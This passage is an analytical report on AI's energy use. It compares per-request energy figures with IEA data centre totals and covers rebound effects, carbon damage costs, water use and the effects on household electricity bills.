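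The better objection is that figures for the same model aren't comparable across services. *Token Arena*'s energy estimates for GPT-OSS 120B varied more than threefold between services, so a single official number would be wrong for most of the model's users. OpenAI, which made the model, couldn't measure its energy use on other companies' servers, but the AI Act puts the reporting duty on the model's provider. For inference, it would fit better to put the duty on the company running the service, which has the meters and token counts.

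A reporting rule would still need a common method. Google's median energy per request could not be compared with an average over all of a rival's requests, even if both companies measured perfectly. A rule could require companies to report total server energy, including idle machines, alongside separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, with PUE listed on its own. Anyone could then calculate an average, which would include the few very large requests that a median can hide. These figures would not rank models fairly, because a provider that processes long documents would look worse than one that answers short questions. A fair ranking would still need fixed workloads like MLPerf's.

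## What the figures mean for the debate over deploying AI at scale

Multiplying the published energy per chatbot request by the number of requests gives less than 1% of the electricity that the world's data centres use. This may mean that AI uses little electricity and other computing uses the rest, or that the published figures cover only a small part of AI's electricity use.

In the simulation in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a billion ordinary requests a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.27 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. If a tenth of the requests are long reasoning replies, the total is 0.62 TWh. The IEA makes a more generous assumption of 10 billion requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, at 1 Wh each:

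10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 = 3.65 TWh a year

Answering all 10 billion requests would take 3.65 TWh over the year, compared with the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. Spread evenly, 3.65 TWh is a constant 417 megawatts. Data centres draw on average 48% of their installed capacity, so a single site of about 0.9 gigawatts could handle all the requests. The IEA tracked 21 large AI sites in the United States, each with a planned capacity of between 0.6 and 5 gigawatts.

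The 485 TWh is an estimate too. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and calculates each one's average power as

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

The IEA then multiplies by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. The result depends on the utilisation it assumes. A server that draws 8 kilowatts at full load and 2 when idle averages 4.4 kilowatts at 40% utilisation and 5.6 at 60%, which is 27% more. Company reports offer only a partial check on the total. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the IEA's total for that year, and the IEA had to work out Amazon's share from its water figures. Still, an error of a quarter in the global total would hardly affect a gap of more than a hundredfold.

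### Where the rest of the electricity goes

Most of the gap comes from conventional data centres, which run websites, cloud storage and companies' own software rather than generative AI. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of GPUs or similar chips, to use about 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025, leaving about 335 TWh for conventional sites.

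However, AI is responsible for most of the growth in data centres' electricity use. If AI-focused sites grew by 50% to reach 150 TWh in 2025, they added about 50 of the roughly 70 TWh that all data centres added that year. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, cites a separate estimate that AI servers in the United States alone used 53 to 76 TWh in 2024. That is roughly compatible with the 100 TWh that the IEA's figures imply for the whole world that year.

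The 150 TWh covers training as well as inference, and inference includes far more than chat. The table compares the known total with some illustrations based on energy figures from earlier sections.

| Use | TWh a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-focused data centres | about 150 | IEA estimate |
| Training and research | about 75 | Assumes every company divides its computing evenly, as OpenAI did in 2025 |
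| 10 billion text requests a day | 3.65 | The IEA's illustration |
| 10 million people using coding agents as heavily as Zeke Hausfather did | 11 | His central estimate of 170 kWh in eight weeks |
| 10 million HunyuanVideo clips a day | 2 | 600 Wh per clip, including the server and building |

The training figure is probably too high, because many firms run models without training any. Even subtracting that figure leaves 75 TWh for inference, and 10 billion text requests would account for a twentieth of that. For coding agents alone to account for the rest, more than 60 million people would have to use them as Hausfather did. Much of the remainder probably goes to AI features in search engines, customer support systems and other business software, whose requests nobody outside the companies can count. The IEA notes that none of the companies that published energy figures per request has said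 how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses.

Idle chips also explain some of the gap between per-request figures and the IEA's total. Google's per-prompt figure includes machines kept ready for Gemini traffic, but chips installed ahead of demand may not yet be assigned to any service. The IEA's total includes those unassigned chips because it counts every server shipped, but no per-request figure does.

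Microsoft's researchers conclude that training, the speed of adoption and the concentration of new sites strain power grids more than the energy used for inference does. The IEA, however, says that the balance of AI's energy use has shifted decisively to inference. Both can be right because the Microsoft calculation covers only text requests.

### One request and the total

The usual argument for not worrying about text requests is that they use little electricity, which is correct for an individual user. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each uses 2.2 kWh a year. At 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, the preliminary American price for July 2026 in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), that electricity costs 40 cents. Giving up the prompts would probably save even less, because the servers would keep running and only the extra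 energy used to process the prompts would be saved.

A person who uses coding agents at Hausfather's rate consumes about 1,100 kWh a year, 500 times as much as the person who sends 20 prompts a day. That is slightly more than a month's electricity for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. Individual use is therefore negligible for someone typing questions into a chatbot, but not for someone running coding agents all day.

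Others argue that individual requests are the wrong thing to look at. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the IEA's 2025 report, points out that good figures for a chatbot query now exist but reveal "less and less" about overall demand as other uses grow.

Data centres' electricity use and emissions are modest by global standards. The IEA expects data centres to account for less than 10% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. It expects their emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

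Data centres have a larger effect on electricity demand in some countries and regions than they do globally. The IEA projects that they will account for nearly half of the growth in electricity use in the United States by 2030, and more than half in Japan. Over half of the capacity planned worldwide is in existing clusters, which the IEA defines as groups of facilities with at least 500 megawatts within 100 kilometres. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 gigawatts of data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator responded with a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts.

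Developers' requests for grid power overstate what they will build, because they often apply in several places for the same project. In Texas, large customers had asked for over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Grid operators still have to plan for some of these requests without knowing which projects will be built.

### Will efficiency contain the growth?

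Past experience supports people who expect efficiency to contain AI's electricity use. Microsoft's researchers recall a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of American electricity by 2010, but data centres used only about 2% that year. A 2015 projection put data centre use at 8,000 TWh in 2030, many times current forecasts. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that data centre workloads rose by 340% in the years before the AI boom, while energy use rose by only 20% to 70%. Energy use per unit of work therefore fell by 61% to 73%.

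Part of that saving came from a one-time move of work out of companies' own server rooms into large, well-run facilities. The average PUE of the largest sites has levelled off at around 1.1, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). Computing equipment used 352 of the 485 TWh that data centres consumed in 2025, according to IEA data. If every data centre matched the largest operators' average PUE of 1.13, the total would fall to 398 TWh, a saving of 87 TWh. That is little more than a year's growth, since data centres' consumption rose by about 70 TWh in 2025.

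Recent totals no longer look contained. Data centres used 360 TWh in 2023, 416 in 2024 and 485 in 2025. Demand for electricity as a whole grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while data centre use grew by 17%. Microsoft's researchers cite estimates of 600 to 800 TWh for 2030 as evidence that alarming forecasts fail, but all four of the IEA's current cases are higher:

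| Case | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off (faster adoption, fewer bottlenecks) | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency (same demand as Base) | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds (slower adoption and investment) | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The Base case already assumes large efficiency gains. Extra measures, such as choosing smaller models for simple tasks, reduce electricity use by 8% in 2030 and 15% in 2035, while weaker demand reduces it by more.

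The opposing view is that efficiency makes the problem worse. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call the part of a saving that extra use cancels the rebound effect:

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving

If efficiency improves by 5% and energy use falls by only 3.5%, the rebound is 30%. A rebound above 100% means the improvement raises total energy use. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) surveys estimates from outside AI. One simulation gives 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, and a study of Spain gives 87%. In both, efficiency still saved some energy.

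For AI, the raw numbers give a much higher result. The IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Without any change in use, inference would then have needed 90% less electricity. AI-focused data centres actually used 50% more in 2025, which gives a rebound of

(90 − (−50)) ÷ 90 = 156%

This overstates the effect of efficiency because it attributes all the growth to cheaper computing. People also took up AI because the models improved and because companies put them into products that hundreds of millions of people already used. Some of the 50% also went to training. The true rebound is unknown because nobody knows how much use would have grown if the cost per token had not fallen.

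For electricity use to rise by half while energy per task fell tenfold, the number of tasks would have to grow 15-fold if the tasks stayed the same. Major providers reported three times as many active users over the year, so each user would need to do five times as many tasks, or the tasks would need to use more energy. More energy-intensive tasks probably explain a good deal of the gap, since reasoning and agents can take hundreds of times as much energy as the chat replies they replace.

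A direct rebound needs elastic demand, meaning that use grows strongly when the price falls. Over the same year, revenue at the major providers rose fivefold while the price of a given amount of computing fell. This is consistent with elastic demand, but better models would also have raised revenue.

Electricity is too small a part of what customers pay for savings on it alone to cause much rebound. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, which is at least $8,000 a year over five years. A kilowatt running all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour uses $700 of electricity. But the improvements that cut energy per token most, such as smaller models and fuller batches, also get more tokens out of each chip, and that does lower the price.

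*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, also describes indirect rebounds, in which people spend the time or money that AI saves them on something else that uses energy. These are even harder to measure, because the extra consumption happens outside the data centre.

For the next year or two, a shortage of hardware may matter more than any of these mechanisms. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. While chips are scarce, companies have a strong incentive to use every one they can get, so a more efficient model produces more tokens from the same electricity. Efficiency would lower total electricity use only if companies responded by buying fewer chips. They aren't doing so yet, since the largest technology companies plan to raise capital spending by 75%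 in 2026. The prediction that efficiency will hold total use down therefore has little support in current data, though it could still come true once demand for AI levels off.

### The damage from one prompt's carbon

The social cost of carbon is a monetary estimate of the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne of CO₂, including harm to health, farming and property far into the future. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate in 2023 was $190 a tonne, in 2020 dollars, compared with an earlier federal figure of $51. Such estimates depend heavily on how much weight they give to harm decades from now.

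Google's median Gemini prompt causes about 0.093 grams of CO₂-equivalent, using the average emissions of the grids that supply Google and including hardware manufacture. The damage is

0.000000093 tonnes × $190 = $0.000018

That is one dollar of climate damage for every 57,000 prompts. Someone who sends 20 such prompts a day causes 13 cents of damage a year. A person who uses coding agents at Hausfather's rate causes about $73 a year at the same grid factor, excluding the hardware.

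The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. At the same price of $190 a tonne, these emissions cause about $33 billion of damage a year. If AI-focused sites cause emissions in proportion to their electricity use, their share is about $10 billion. At $51 a tonne, both figures would be a little over a quarter as large. The damage falls on people around the world, mostly in the future, regardless of where the data centre is or who sent the prompt.

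### Air and water

CO₂ spreads evenly around the world, but the harm from other air pollution caused by power generation depends on who lives downwind, so no single figure per kilowatt-hour can describe it. A data centre on the grid shares responsibility for the exhaust of many power stations with every other customer, whereas one that runs its own gas turbines or diesel generators releases exhaust close to its neighbours.

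The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas power must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because AI servers change their power draw abruptly and the site needs backup when a generator fails. About 70 gigawatts of such projects are planned but only 5.6 are under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, so most of the pollution they could cause has not happened yet. Residents near existing sites already complain of noise and polluting generators, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). The article also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which more than half of Americans said that data centres are mostly bad for the environment.

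Water shows the same difference between the request and the site. At Google's 0.26 mL each, 10 billion prompts a day would evaporate 2.6 million litres. A single data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, cooled with Google's average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, evaporates about the same:

100,000 kW × 24 h × 1.15 L/kWh = 2.8 million litres a day

That amount of water would be hard to detect in any river if it were spread across a worldwide company's sites, but taking it all from one small basin might cause a shortage in a drought. Judging the harm therefore requires the site's daily withdrawal and the local supply in the driest months.

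### Electricity bills

Whether data centres raise household bills depends on how a utility's fixed costs change. Power stations and lines usually account for 40% to 60% of the cost of an electricity system, according to the IEA, and customers pay for them however much electricity is used. For example, a hypothetical utility that sells 10 TWh a year, with fixed costs of $600 million a year and fuel costs of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, has an average price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre bought another 2 TWh a year and fuel costs per kilowatt-hour stayed the same, the average price would fall to 9 cents with no new fixed costs, but would rise above 10 cents if fixed costs grew by more than $120 million a year.

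| Situation | Fixed costs | Sales | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $600 million | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| The grid has room to spare | $600 million | 12 TWh | 9.0 cents |
| The utility must build for $200 million a year | $800 million | 12 TWh | 10.7 cents |
| It builds, and the data centre uses half as much as planned | $800 million | 11 TWh | 11.3 cents |

The last case is a real danger because data centres fill up with servers gradually and often reserve more grid capacity than they need, so a utility may build for demand that arrives late or never. If the data centre paid the extra $200 million itself, the other customers would be better off than before.

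US studies have found that data centres can raise or lower electricity prices, usually by a small amount. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them, comparing prices from 2020 to 2025 with an estimate of prices without the new sites. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the data centres raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase. That adds $1.70 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kWh a month. The data centres raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about 15% of the increase in those prices.

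A working paper from MIT covers a longer period, 2010 to 2024, and finds that data centres raised average household electricity prices by 2.1%. At the July 2026 price, that is about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or nearly $4 a month for the same household. By contrast, a study by the Electric Power Research Institute found that doubling data centre capacity between 2019 and 2024 was associated with a 4% fall in home electricity prices. Research by the Brattle Group and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found lower costs in some regions. The example of the invented utility shows how all of these findings could be true in places with different amounts of spare capacity.

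The Harvard and Pennsylvania team found a price increase from colocation centres but no discernible increase from the big technology companies' own data centres. Large companies may negotiate contracts that cover more of the costs they cause, though the study doesn't establish the reason. One of its three authors, Serguei Netessine, was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026. According to Harvard, none of the three received research funding from the companies discussed.

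National averages can hide serious local price increases. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and neighbouring states, holds auctions to set what power stations are paid to be available in future years. That price reached the regulatory limit in successive auctions, and PJM's independent market monitor named expected data centre demand as a key cause. Delays in connecting new power stations and changes to the auction rules also contributed. In Texas, however, prices for electricity to be delivered up to 2030 were roughly flat in March 2026, which suggests that traders expected supply to keep up with demand.

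A study reported in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of those costs. Part of any price increase is a transfer from customers to the owners of power stations. This transfer hurts customers, but adding it to the climate damage would mix a redistribution of money with a loss to everyone.

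These studies cover the period before the large build-out. The IEA expects American data centres' electricity use to rise from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030. The effect on bills will depend largely on policy. In January 2027, Virginia will introduce a separate tariff, with minimum payments and exit fees, for customers above 25 megawatts that use power steadily. Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 megawatts about twice what other large customers pay. Legislators in Georgia considered a ban on passing data centre costs to other consumers but chose more flexible protections instead.

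A cheaper remedy is for data centres to use less electricity when the grid is under most strain. The IEA finds that if they did so for 9 to 88 hours a year (0.1% to 1% of the time), existing grids could take all the new data centre capacity expected by 2035. Operators have little incentive to agree, because idle chips cost them far more than the electricity they would save. The offer of a faster grid connection may be a stronger incentive.

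### Energy that AI might save

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that existing applications, if industries adopted them widely, could save 13.5 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 through better control of factories, buildings and vehicles. That is roughly 3,750 TWh, three times what the IEA projects all data centres will use that year in its Base case.

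This saving is a potential, not a forecast. Many companies would have to adopt the tools within ten years, and the IEA says that missing data, cautious regulation and a lack of skills stand in the way. Lower energy costs could also cause a rebound in energy use. Faster economic growth from AI might add 6 to 19 exajoules to world energy demand. Combining the savings with this extra demand and the 4.3 exajoules for data centres gives anything from a net saving of about 3 exajoules to a net increase of about 10. The IEA declines to combine the figures because they differ so much in certainty. Its projection for data centres is based on shipments and construction, while the savings are extrapolated from case studies.

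Most of the savings also have little to do with chatbots. Many of the systems that manage buildings or forecast wind power use older machine-learning methods or small specialised models. These need a tiny fraction of the computing that a large language model does, so companies can install them without building another gigawatt of GPUs. The 13.5 exajoules therefore supports using AI in the energy industry, but it is weak evidence that generative AI inference offsets its own electricity use.

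Generative AI's measured benefits are mostly time savings. In trials that the IEA lists, professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster and customer support workers completed 15% more work. The time saved can be worth far more than the carbon damage. Hausfather's median coding session caused about 4 cents of damage at $190 a tonne, which a programmer on $50 an hour earns in three seconds. But the programmer and the employer receive the benefit, while other people bear the damage. A carbon price at that level would make users pay for the carbon damage and would hardly discourage anyone. It would not help neighbours who breathe generator exhaust or households that pay for power lines.
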